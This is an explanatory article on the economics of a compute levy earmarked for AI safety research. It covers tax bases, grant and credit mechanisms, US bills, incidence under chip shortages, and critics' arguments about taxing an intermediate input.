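# Economic effects of a compute levy that pays for AI safety research

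## What a compute levy for safety research is

A compute levy is a tax on the processing power, or compute, that companies use to train and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed in data centres by the thousand. Training a model takes a very large amount of compute, and answering each user request afterwards, called inference, takes a small additional amount. A government could tax the chips, the electricity or capacity of data centres, the processing operations, or the tokens, which are the fragments of words that language models read and write.

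Under a compute levy for safety research, the government earmarks the revenue by law for work that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as testing for dangerous abilities or developing methods for inspecting what goes on inside a model. Capability research, which aims at more powerful systems, formally gets none of it. The usual argument for public money is that safety work helps many people who never paid for it. Faivre and Cen (2026) make this point in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* about auditing, evaluation tools and incident reporting, which they think no single company will fully fund.

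Economists have written about compute taxes, AI races and safety spending, but no published model seems to combine a compute levy with safety research funded by its revenue. Working out the effects therefore requires joining these literatures to standard tax theory.

### What the government could charge

There is no standard token to tax, although AI providers already count tokens to bill their customers. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, point out that each company splits text in its own way, so the same prompt produces different counts on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A company can also change its method later, which would leave Congress taxing a quantity that the taxpayer defines. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, raised a similar objection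 in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Charging a percentage of the tokens' price avoids the counting problem, but the price is unclear when a company runs its own model inside its own products and no money changes hands.

Faivre and Cen note another gap in token taxes, which fall mainly on inference and miss most of the training that produces new models. This omission matters if the concern is the development of ever more powerful systems.

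A tax on purchases of compute, such as rented server time, covers both training and inference. A company can avoid it by building its own data centre, since it then buys no server time. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use as well, and observe that this only makes sense as a charge per unit, because internal use has no sale price. A charge per operation comes closer to taxing compute itself than a charge per hour, because an hour on an old chip delivers far less processing than an hour on a new one, but operations are harder to meter.

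Electricity is the simplest of these quantities to measure. A charge per kilowatt-hour covers training, inference and privately owned data centres, but it cannot separate AI from other computing, and Wamhoff and colleagues warn that utilities do not monitor power that a data centre generates on its own site. The charge on a given amount of compute also shrinks as chips become more efficient. A levy on capacity would instead charge an idle data centre as much as a busy one. Ohio's utilities regulator already does something similar through an electricity tariff rather than a tax. For up to 12 years, large data centres must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less.

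An advantage of taxing chips is that few companies sell them, so a tax authority could collect the levy at the sale or at the border. Chips already in place would not be taxed, so a newcomer equipping its first data centre would pay on all its chips, while an established rival would pay only as it replaced old hardware. If a government taxed chips, electricity and tokens together, it would tax the same compute three times.

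The choice of base also depends on whether the tax should discourage anything. A flat tax suits carbon because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. But if the danger of AI lies in pushing the frontier, the first company to train a model of a given power adds much more risk than the tenth, and a flat compute levy would charge them the same. This is a serious objection to using the levy to price risk, but it matters much less if the levy exists to raise money. According to Faivre and Cen, the rate of a tax that funds oversight need not track the harm closely and should stay as low as its purpose allows.

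### How the money reaches researchers

A grant pays for work in advance. An agency chooses among proposals, a university or nonprofit hires people and buys compute, and the public bears the loss if the work produces nothing useful.

A tax credit lets a company subtract from its tax bill part of what it spends on a purpose named in the law. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a credit for staff training in a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. The credit would cover 30 percent of what a company spends on AI training for its staff, up to 2,500 dollars per employee each year, so it would give no incentive to spend more than about 8,300 dollars per employee. A similar credit for safety research would do little at present for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways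 to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). For the credit to benefit them, lawmakers would have to pay it in cash or set it against the levy itself. They would also have to check what companies claim, because a company could describe ordinary debugging as safety research.

With a bounty, the government pays only when someone delivers a specified result, such as a test that finds hidden instructions in a model with a given accuracy. Researchers cover their own costs until then, so bounties favour people who can afford to wait. Bounties also require a result that a judge can check, and much safety research does not produce one.

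Earmarking is an old practice. Faivre and Cen cite US fuel taxes, which feed the Highway Trust Fund, and the fees on tobacco companies that help pay for tobacco regulation. California raised its tobacco taxes after a 2016 ballot measure and directed part of the money to programmes that include prevention lessons in schools. Earmarking limits what a legislature can spend the revenue on, which makes it harder to move the money when needs change.

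### Who has proposed what

The closest matches to a compute levy for safety research are informal proposals that circulated online when GPT-4 was new. One would tax a model in proportion to its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) multiplied by the bytes of its training data. This is nearly a tax on compute, since the processing that training requires grows roughly with that product. If the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text were 1 billion dollars, the tax on a small model that detects skin cancer would be 73 cents. Safety research is one of several suggested uses for the money. Another proposal would tax profits from AI and give grants to nonprofit safety researchers, partly to replace safety jobs that might be lost as investment fell. By its estimate, about 400 people worked in the field in 2022, and paying them 400,000 dollars each would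 cost 160 million dollars a year. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research.

Policy specialists have considered a much wider range of taxes. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists 34, sorted by who would pay, from data-centre operators to employers and wealthy heirs, and recommends none over the others. At least five fall on compute or something close to it: taxes on data-centre electricity, cloud computing, computer equipment and tokens, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Faivre and Cen ask what a tax is for before considering what it should fall on. They name three purposes: to discourage harm, to redistribute gains and to pay for oversight. Paying for oversight is the closest to funding safety research, although much of the oversight they have in mind is auditing and enforcement.

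In Congress the money would go elsewhere.

| Proposal | What companies would pay | Main uses of the money |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 (Casar, Foushee, Jacobs) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is larger; rates rise with unemployment | Job grants and training |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | A one-time 50% tax, paid in shares | Dividends, housing, other public needs |
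| Wyden proposal | A new excise tax, and changes to the tax treatment of AI data centres | In part, help for displaced workers |
| Warren proposal | A fee on the electricity of large data centres | Investment in workers |
| Schatz draft | An excise tax on AI companies' revenue | Hiring of displaced workers by states and localities |

Safety research is not among the purposes listed in the accounts cited here of three AI tax proposals by members of Congress. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced H.R. 10044 on 6 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). A PolicyRisk summary of the bill lists 17 fields for its job grants, including child care and infrastructure, and says training is capped at 20 percent of the fund each year. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would apply to companies with 200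 million dollars or more in annual AI sales, Newsday (2026) reported. Wamhoff and colleagues estimate that the Sanders fund would start at around 7 trillion dollars and pay a first dividend of about 1,000 dollars per American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) also lists housing among the fund's uses. Senator Brian Schatz's plan is known mainly from press accounts such as Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026).

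No enacted levy seems to pay for AI safety research. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity, but they name no law that sends such revenue to safety research. They may have missed a small or foreign scheme. The US government currently pays for its own AI testing from the general budget, on a modest scale. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation was due up to 10 million dollars in fiscal year 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a bipartisan draft bill would authorise 100 million dollars a year for the centre.

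Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then hold both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, but a tax can pass by simple majority through budget reconciliation. Because a Republican president could still veto such a tax, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new AI law as uncertain.

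### One percent of 700 billion dollars

If companies spend 700 billion dollars a year on compute, a 1 percent levy would raise 7 billion dollars, assuming nobody changes their behaviour in response. That is 70 times the yearly sum in the draft bill for the federal centre. The 700 billion is a round figure close to what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. This is not a revenue forecast, because that investment also covers land, offices and warehouses, and the figure leaves out every other buyer of compute.

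Paying the levy is a transfer. When a cloud company sends 7 million dollars to the treasury, purchasing power changes hands, but nobody works an extra hour and no chip changes its task. When an agency then spends the 7 million on safety research, it uses people and chips that could have improved products or served customers. What they would have produced there is the resource cost of the research. The dividend in the Sanders bill, by contrast, would be a transfer both when the money is collected and when it is paid out, because the households that receive the cash decide what to buy with it. A tax can also stop trades that were worth making, and economists call the value lost that way deadweight loss. This loss is in addition to the resource cost, and the 7 billion dollars of revenue does not measure it.

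Whether "real output" falls depends on what one counts. The word "real" only means that price changes have been taken out.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. National accountants value publicly funded research at its cost and count it as investment. If companies spend 7 billion dollars less on domestically produced data-centre equipment and spending on publicly funded research rises by the same amount, measured GDP for that year can stay the same while its composition changes. This requires people and machines to move between the two uses without standing idle. It holds for that year only, because having fewer data centres may reduce later production.

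The output of AI services, meaning the work AI systems do for their users, can fall in that same year because GPUs running safety tests are not available to serve customers.

Household consumption is a third quantity, and the one closest to living standards. It does not include safety research, which households do not buy. In an economy already using all its workers and equipment, more safety research leaves less for consumption today or for the investment that supports consumption later. If the research succeeds, part of its benefit is preventing accidents, and GDP does not count accidents that were prevented.

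### Incidence, rent and elasticity

The company that pays the levy may not be the one that bears its cost. Economists call the final division of a tax's cost its incidence. In the example, cloud companies might pay the 7 billion dollars and raise their prices by the full 1 percent, in which case AI developers and their users would bear the cost. Chip makers might instead cut their prices to keep up sales, in which case their shareholders would bear it.

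How far a levy moves prices depends partly on how much profit there is to absorb it. Suppose a data centre costs 1 billion dollars, and investors need a profit of at least 100 million dollars a year to build it. That 100 million is the normal return. If the data centre makes a profit of 250 million, the other 150 million is rent, which is profit beyond what investors needed. A levy of 10 million dollars a year would leave this project well worth building. If the profit were only 105 million, the same levy would push it below the normal return, and investors would not build another data centre like it.

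Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought that follows a 1 percent change in price. Suppose the levy raises the price of compute by the full 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5 (leaving off the minus sign), purchases fall by half a percent, to 696.5 billion dollars before tax, and the levy raises 6.97 billion. With an elasticity of 2, purchases fall to 686 billion and the levy raises 6.86 billion. At such a low rate, elasticity has little effect on the safety budget, but it does change how much compute the economy gives up, which is 3.5 billion dollars' worth in the first case and 14 billion in the second.

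## The view that the levy only reduces profits

The argument that a compute levy costs the economy almost nothing follows an old argument about land. The supply of land is fixed, so a tax does not reduce it. Tenants already pay as much as the land is worth to them, so landlords cannot recover the tax by raising rents. The tax reduces landlords' income without reducing the harvest. If the supply of chips and data centres is as fixed as that of land, a levy on compute would take money from their owners and leave AI companies training and running models almost as before.

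### The rule for a small levy

In a compute market with many buyers and sellers, none large enough to set the price, a levy of t percent opens a gap between the price buyers pay and the price sellers keep. If the buyers' price rises by b percent, the sellers' price falls by the rest of the levy, t − b percent.

Both sides react. Let D be the elasticity of demand, again without its minus sign, so that buyers cut their purchases by D × b percent. Let S be the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the quantity sellers offer when the price they keep changes by 1 percent. Sellers then cut what they offer by S × (t − b) percent. The market balances only when the two cuts are equal:

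D × b = S × (t − b)

Solving for b gives the buyers' part of the levy:

b = t × S / (S + D)

The quantity sold falls by D times that amount:

fall in quantity = t × S × D / (S + D)

The pass-through, S / (S + D), is the share of the levy that is added to the buyer's price. The side that responds less to price bears more of the levy. The table applies this formula to a 1 percent levy on 700 billion dollars of compute, with D equal to 1 and illustrative values of S.

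| Elasticity of supply (S) | Buyers bear | Sellers bear | Fall in compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 100%, or 7 billion dollars | none |
| 0.2 | 17%, or 1.2 billion | 83%, or 5.8 billion | 0.17% |
| 5 | 83%, or 5.8 billion | 17%, or 1.2 billion | 0.83% |

When S is zero, the levy changes only the sellers' income, as a levy on land does. The earlier example, in which the price of compute rose by the full 1 percent, is the opposite case, where S is unlimited.

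If the price elasticity of supply is S, a 1 percent levy reduces the quantity sold by at most S percent, however sensitive buyers are to price. With S at 0.2 and buyers who would leave at the smallest price increase, sellers absorb nearly the whole levy and sales still fall by less than 0.2 percent. Someone defending the view therefore needs to show only that S is small, and does not need to know how much AI companies would cut back if prices rose.

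The rule does not depend on who sends the payment to the treasury. Faivre and Cen consider this a drawback, because a legislature that wants a particular company to bear the cost cannot be sure that it will.

### Evidence of a shortage

Memory is among the tightest parts of the supply chain. AI chips need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that it expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, because the most advanced processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. Samsung expects a shortage until 2028. It says it has in effect allocated all its 2027 output of high-bandwidth memory, according to UDN's *三星喊記憶體缺到2028 預估長期供貨協議將包下七成產能*.

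TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, says demand exceeds supply even after it has checked its customers' finances and the electricity available to their data centres. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that the company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Electricity also limits supply, because new data centres can wait years for a grid connection. TSMC has sent a team to the United States to look at power supply and construction there.

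Cloud companies describe the same shortage from the buyers' side. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that customer demand still exceeded supply, according to The Tribune's *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said his company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers use the new capacity almost as fast as it arrives, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026).

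All of these companies gain when investors believe in a long shortage. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) makes this point about the memory makers, while accepting that their forecasts have substance. Rental prices are better evidence. The hourly rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose from 2.69 dollars in early August 2026 to 3.28 dollars a month later, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. An old chip normally gets cheaper when better ones come out. Even the six-year-old A100 rents for more than it did in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Of everything in the AI market, old chips come closest to having a fixed supply, as land does. Nobody can add to the stock of six-year-old chips, so their rising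 price reflects what buyers will pay and has little to do with what a chip costs to make.

Some sellers ration compute, so prices do not reflect the whole shortage. Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it agreed earlier, and plans to reprice in its next fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Microsoft has given its Copilot assistant priority over Azure cloud customers for chips, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*. A seller who charges less than buyers would pay can add the levy to the price without losing sales. Buyers would then bear the levy, but the amount of compute in use would not change. A shortage is therefore better support for the claim that the levy would not reduce output than for the claim that sellers would bear it.

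Long contracts also affect who bears the levy. Samsung thinks it increasingly likely that long-term agreements will cover 60 to 70 percent of its capacity up to 2030. If such a contract fixes a price and does not mention new taxes, the party that remits the levy bears it until the contract ends, whatever the elasticities are.

### Data centres that cannot move

Companies can shift profits between countries on paper, but a data centre depends on a site, a substation and a grid connection. *The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026) therefore proposes that large AI data centres pay about 2 dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity into a fund that pays dividends to citizens. Its example is a campus in Abilene, Texas. In the two years after construction began there, xAI looked at the site and built elsewhere, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion, and Microsoft leased some of the remaining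 capacity, but the campus stayed where it was.

A data centre that cannot leave could still shut down if the levy pushed its running costs above its revenue. Valenti puts the Abilene campus at 400,000 chips when complete, with an electricity bill of around half a billion dollars a year, or about 14 cents per chip-hour if the chips run all year. Renting a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, cost 6.75 dollars an hour in September 2026, so a 1 percent levy would add about 7 cents. An owner who has already paid for the chips would give up more than 6 dollars an hour by switching one off, so the levy would not make shutting down worthwhile.

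The argument covers only data centres that already exist. Valenti concedes that companies can put new capacity anywhere, and says the royalty must therefore stay trivial, at a twentieth to a fiftieth of the usual gap in power prices between regions. That implies a gap of 40 to 100 dollars per megawatt-hour. A 1 percent levy on compute is much larger than Valenti's royalty. The Abilene campus draws about 3 kilowatts per chip, so a levy of 7 cents per chip-hour is equivalent to roughly 22 dollars per megawatt-hour. That is between a fifth and a half of the regional gap, which is enough for a company to notice when choosing a site.

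### Taxing a monopolist's profit

The rule for a small levy assumes competition, but companies such as Nvidia and TSMC face little of it. For sellers with market power, defenders of the view can cite a result about profit taxes. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which a single company produces AI and holds back output to keep its price high. A tax on its profit at any rate below 100 percent changes neither price nor output. The company keeps the same fraction of every dollar of profit, so the plan that earned the most before the tax still does after it. At exactly 100 percent, the company is indifferent between all plans, and Jackson and Kanik assume that it then produces as much as a competitive industry would.

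A made-up example shows why the result holds and when it stops holding. A chip costs 20,000 dollars to make, and the seller can sell either 40 chips at 60,000 dollars each or 35 chips at 65,000 dollars each.

| Seller's choice | Profit with no tax | Profit after a 25% profit tax | Profit after a levy of 10,000 dollars per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chips at 60,000 dollars | 1,600,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
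| 35 chips at 65,000 dollars | 1,575,000 | 1,181,250 | 1,225,000 |

The profit tax lowers the profit at both prices by a quarter, so the seller keeps the price at 60,000 dollars. The levy makes each chip more expensive to sell, so the seller earns more by selling fewer chips at the higher price. The example uses a large levy to make the switch visible, and a small one would change the most profitable price by less. But a compute levy is a charge on sales, so the result for profit taxes does not apply to it.

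The result does apply to some other proposals for taxing AI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that shareholders would bear most of a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares, such as the one in Senator Sanders's bill. That is plausible for existing companies, because a government that owns half the shares receives half of any profit, so the most profitable price stays the same.

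Even for a true profit tax, the model leaves out important upfront investment. Its AI producer hires workers and sells what they make, but has no factory to finance years ahead and no earlier research to pay for, so all its profit is rent. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether monopoly profits speed up the development of AI.

### Profits that pay for the next factory

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026. TSMC's was 66.4 percent in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Defenders of the view can cite these margins as evidence of economic rent that a levy could tax. If Nvidia absorbed a 1 percent levy on its data-centre sales for the October quarter, it would lose about 1.1 billion dollars out of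 a net income of 65.3 billion.

Income that looks like rent once a factory is running may have been the reason for building it. Suppose a company considers a memory plant that costs 10 billion dollars, including a normal return. The plant will earn 16 billion above its running costs if the shortage lasts and 4.4 billion if a glut comes. With even odds, it can expect to earn 10.2 billion, so the company builds it. If the shortage does last, a government sees 6 billion dollars of apparent rent and could take half a billion without harming that plant. But if the company had expected the government to take half a billion in the good case, its expected earnings would have been 9.95 billion, and it would not have built the plant.

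A surprise levy could avoid this problem once. But safety research needs money every year, and investors will expect to pay a levy that funds a permanent programme. They may also expect the rate to rise.

The industry is already investing its profits in new capacity. TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, up from the four or five that used to be normal, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and the company has indicated it might pay suppliers in advance so they can expand faster.

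A 1 percent levy would not necessarily stop these projects. A company with margins like TSMC's is unlikely to cancel a factory over it, and Samsung lists slow equipment deliveries and rising construction costs among the factors that will limit its output in 2028, even if it invests much more in 2027. Barely profitable projects are more likely to belong to cloud companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out. The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) reported rising bond yields at one of them, CoreWeave, and growing doubts among investors about how the industry will pay for its data centres. The industry's average profit is a poor measure of how close these companies are to giving up a project.

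If supply does catch up, much of the rent disappears. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy that AI has largely automated. It assumes competitive hardware markets, so the net return on AI hardware falls to zero. The only lasting surplus is the markup that the owner of the AI model charges, and the size of that markup is also an assumption. The result is still a reasonable picture of an industry that can expand easily. Such an industry would end up close to the bottom row of the first table, with buyers bearing most of the levy and output falling by nearly as much as the levy rate.

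### How long output can stay the same

Supply is not completely fixed even in the first months. Memory makers can sell to data centres or to manufacturers of ordinary computers and phones, and Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) notes that they currently have an incentive to favour data centres. A levy on AI hardware alone would slightly weaken that incentive, so some memory would go back into laptops. AI would lose a little compute, while total memory output would stay the same.

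The time it takes to build factories sets the longer limit. In October 2026, TSMC announced another factory in Tainan, where it plans to start mass production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half later, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Memory can take longer, since one new $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not start until 2030. This time is counted from when investors come to expect the levy, which may be well before anyone pays it. For example, a law passed in 2027 that took effect in 2029 could change factory plans in 2027.

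If investors first expected a 1 percent levy at the end of 2026, the claim that it leaves output unchanged holds for 2027 and probably for part of 2028. The claim weakens after that, as new factories and data centres, whose owners took the levy into account, make up more of the total. By 2030 there is little reason to rely on it.

The period could also be shorter if the shortage ends early. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that investors were reconsidering whether the spending boom would end in oversupply. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also identifies overcapacity as a risk. In a glut, rents for chips fall towards the cost of running them. Owners of the oldest machines would then have little profit left to absorb a levy, and some would switch the machines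 off.

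## The view that the levy lowers output

Output stays the same only until companies build new factories and data centres with the levy in mind. After that, the economy builds less compute, and companies that use AI to produce other goods and services pay more for it. Critics of compute taxes see this higher cost as the main problem. Most oppose taxes meant to slow automation or pay for benefits, but their point about costs applies to any charge on compute.

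### A tax on something companies use to make other things

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, classes compute as an intermediate input, a good that companies buy to make something else, as a bakery buys flour. Compute goes into drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and medical imaging, he argues, so a tax on it raises the cost of all of them. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* contrasts compute with cigarettes, which governments tax because they want people to smoke less. It argues that less use of AI would also mean fewer of the inventions that build on it.

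The levy leads companies to choose less efficient methods. Suppose an insurer can check a batch of claims with 100 dollars of compute or 100.50 dollars of clerks' time. Without the levy, it uses compute. A 1 percent levy raises the compute bill to 101 dollars, so the insurer switches to clerks. Each batch then uses 50 cents more of the economy's labour and equipment, and the treasury collects no levy on it.

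Critics also say that the cost builds up along the supply chain. Albrecht compares a compute tax with tariffs, saying that a 10 percent tariff on imported car parts becomes a 30 percent tax on the finished car. A single charge on one input cannot grow like that. If compute is half of an AI company's costs, and AI services are a fifth of a software company's costs, a 1 percent levy that everyone passes on in full raises the price of the software by 0.1 percent. The percentage shrinks because each company has other costs that the levy does not apply to. The amount in dollars can still grow. If two companies in a row set their prices 20 percent above cost, one dollar of levy adds 1.44 dollars to the final price.

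The tax builds up when a government charges it at every sale. Take a 1 percent tax on the price of tokens. An AI developer sells tokens to a legal-software company for 100 dollars. The software company turns them into draft contracts, also made of tokens, and sells these to a review service for 200 dollars. The review service sells its own output to a law firm for 300 dollars. The treasury collects 6 dollars, or 2 percent of the final price, while a single company that did all three jobs would pay 3 dollars. The tax analyst Adam Michel objects to taxes on AI's inputs in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* because the burden depends on the number of production stages and companies gain by avoiding taxable purchases. A tax on every sale would favour the largest AI companies, which already do more of the stages themselves. A levy charged once, on chips, would avoid the repeated tax,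 but the insurer would still switch to clerks.

Michel and Albrecht expect workers to bear part of the cost, because people with fewer and older tools produce less and earn less. Michel cites a review in which 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That looks about ten times too high, because in the standard model, where capital earns roughly a third of national income, the same increase raises wages by about a third of 1 percent. Wages would still fall if investors can easily put their money elsewhere.

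History offers some support for this view. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, a Tax Foundation article, Alex Muresianu asks readers to imagine a 19th-century tax designed to slow down railroads, and notes that tariffs on capital goods held back growth in the 1890s. Those tariffs were many times higher than 1 percent, so they are weak evidence of how much a small levy would do. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, a 2026 Fortune article, Muresianu (spelled Muresiano there) and the foundation's president, Daniel Bunn, recall that the early United States relied on tariffs and excise taxes because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries. Better technology later let governments tax income and consumption broadly, and a tax on compute would go back to the narrow kind. Like those early taxes, a chip levy appeals because it is easy to collect.

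### The 1971 result on production

The critics' strongest theoretical support comes from Diamond and Mirrlees's *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). They studied how a government should raise money when it cannot fit each person's tax bill to their circumstances and so has to tax what people buy and sell. Such taxes distort people's choices, and they examined whether the government should distort producers' choices too.

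They found that in general it should not. Their argument separates the prices consumers face, which determine what they buy and how well off they are, from the prices producers face. Taxes make up the difference. Because the government can tax every consumer good, it can choose consumer prices without changing the prices that guide producers.

Suppose production is wasteful, meaning the economy could make more of everything from the same labour and materials. The government could then slightly lower the price of something that people buy and no household sells, such as electricity. Demand would change only a little, and the economy could meet it by wasting less. Some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off, so the original taxes were not the best available. Production under the best taxes therefore cannot be wasteful in this way.

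The insurer's choice is wasteful in this sense. It pays 101 dollars for compute that its supplier provides for 100, so it picks a method that uses more resources. To prevent this, all producers must face the same price for an input, which rules out a tax on sales between companies but not a tax on the AI services that households buy for themselves.

The result also holds when the government needs money for a public purpose. Diamond and Mirrlees include in one diagram a government that needs a fixed amount of labour for national defence, and production should still be efficient. A budget for safety research is the same sort of need, so on this reasoning a government that wanted 7 billion dollars for it would do better to tax household consumption than compute.

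The result depends on several conditions:

- Producers compete and take prices as given.
- Companies make no profit above the normal return, or the government takes all of it.
- The government can set every tax on consumer goods that it needs.
- Production does no uncompensated harm to consumers.

Diamond and Mirrlees call the absence of profits "a critical assumption" and show that the argument can fail when taxes on goods are unavailable. The result still holds in some later models even when companies pay dividends to households.

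The AI industry does not meet these conditions. Nvidia sets its own prices and keeps most of its profit, and the United States has no value-added tax (VAT), the broad consumption tax that other rich countries use. The proof that a compute levy is a mistake therefore does not apply, though the levy could still be a mistake. A levy that sellers partly absorb could recover some of any profits that escape other taxes. But when a seller charges far more than cost, buyers already use too little of the product, and a levy makes them use even less.

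### Which AI taxes fit which economy

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this theory to AI in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, which divides the future into two stages. In the first, machines do more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. Wage taxes raise less, so Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments should rely more on taxing consumption. Compute and robots are capital, and in their model a tax on the normal return to capital does worse than a consumption tax because it discourages saving and investment.

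In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption. Taxes on human consumption then miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood model a single AI system that owns all the capital. Each year the government takes a fixed share of the output that the system does not spend on its own goals and gives it to people, and the system reinvests the rest. The more the government takes now, the more slowly the capital grows. In the simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4 percent a year. In a variant with fast growth, where people are less willing to wait to consume, the best rate is about 11 percent.

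| Tax | What it falls on | Korinek and Lockwood's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Computing hardware or its use in production | Mainly for the second stage, with AI development exempt |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly for the second stage, on robots that AI systems own |
| Token tax | AI-generated text, images and video | Suits the first stage if only final users pay |
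| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic home cleaning | Suits the first stage |
| Digital services tax | AI services sold to consumers | Suits the first stage, collected with existing consumption taxes |

Albrecht observes that a token tax with an exemption for businesses amounts to an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services. It would not cover training or most of the compute that companies use in their own work.

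Korinek and Lockwood call compute taxes a secondary option in the first stage, for a government that cannot raise consumption taxes far enough. They treat the makers of compute separately from its owners. If chip makers earn monopoly rents, taxing those rents is an efficient way to raise money. This supports a tax on Nvidia's excess profits, but not a charge per chip.

Critics most often quote a much blunter line, which compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Albrecht credits the comparison to Korinek and Lockwood, and the Reason Foundation attributes it to their Brookings study. It comes from Korinek and Lockwood (2026), *The future of tax policy*, a short article that Brookings published on 8 January 2026 to present the working paper's findings. It does not appear in the paper's main text. The article also calls a compute tax "a self-defeating policy", which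 goes further than the paper's "secondary option". It discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic and says the company had no input. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has since made the same comparison with tractors in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026).

The Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft, is less worried about taxing capital. Most governments already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever theory recommends. He thinks such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit may far outweigh the lost investment. He does not try to measure legitimacy. His argument is mainly about a future of great abundance, in which discouraging some investment would matter little, so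 it is a weaker argument for a levy in 2027.

### How large the loss is

None of these critics estimates the loss from a 1 percent levy, so this calculation is only illustrative. In the earlier case in which the industry can expand easily, with a supply elasticity of 5 and a demand elasticity of 1, the levy reduces sales of compute by 0.83 percent, or about 5.8 billion dollars out of 700 billion.

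If chips and data centres sell at cost, this does little damage. Some of the purchases that disappear were worth barely more than they cost to supply. None was worth more than 1 percent above cost, or the buyer would have paid the levy. On average the loss is half of 1 percent:

deadweight loss = ½ × 1% × 0.83% × 700 billion ≈ 29 million dollars

That is less than half a cent for each dollar of revenue. As Albrecht warns, the loss grows with the square of the rate, because a higher levy stops more purchases, and more valuable ones. At 2 percent, the loss would be about 117 million dollars.

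Each sale that a levy prevents causes a larger loss when the seller charges a markup. Suppose a chip costs 15,000 dollars to make and sells for 30,000, and a buyer values it at 30,200. A 1 percent levy, passed on in full, raises the price to 30,300 dollars, so the buyer doesn't buy it. The economy loses a chip worth 30,200 dollars to the buyer and saves 15,000 in production costs, for a net loss of 15,200 dollars, of which 15,000 is the seller's lost profit. If the chip had cost 30,000 dollars to make, the net loss would have been 200 dollars.

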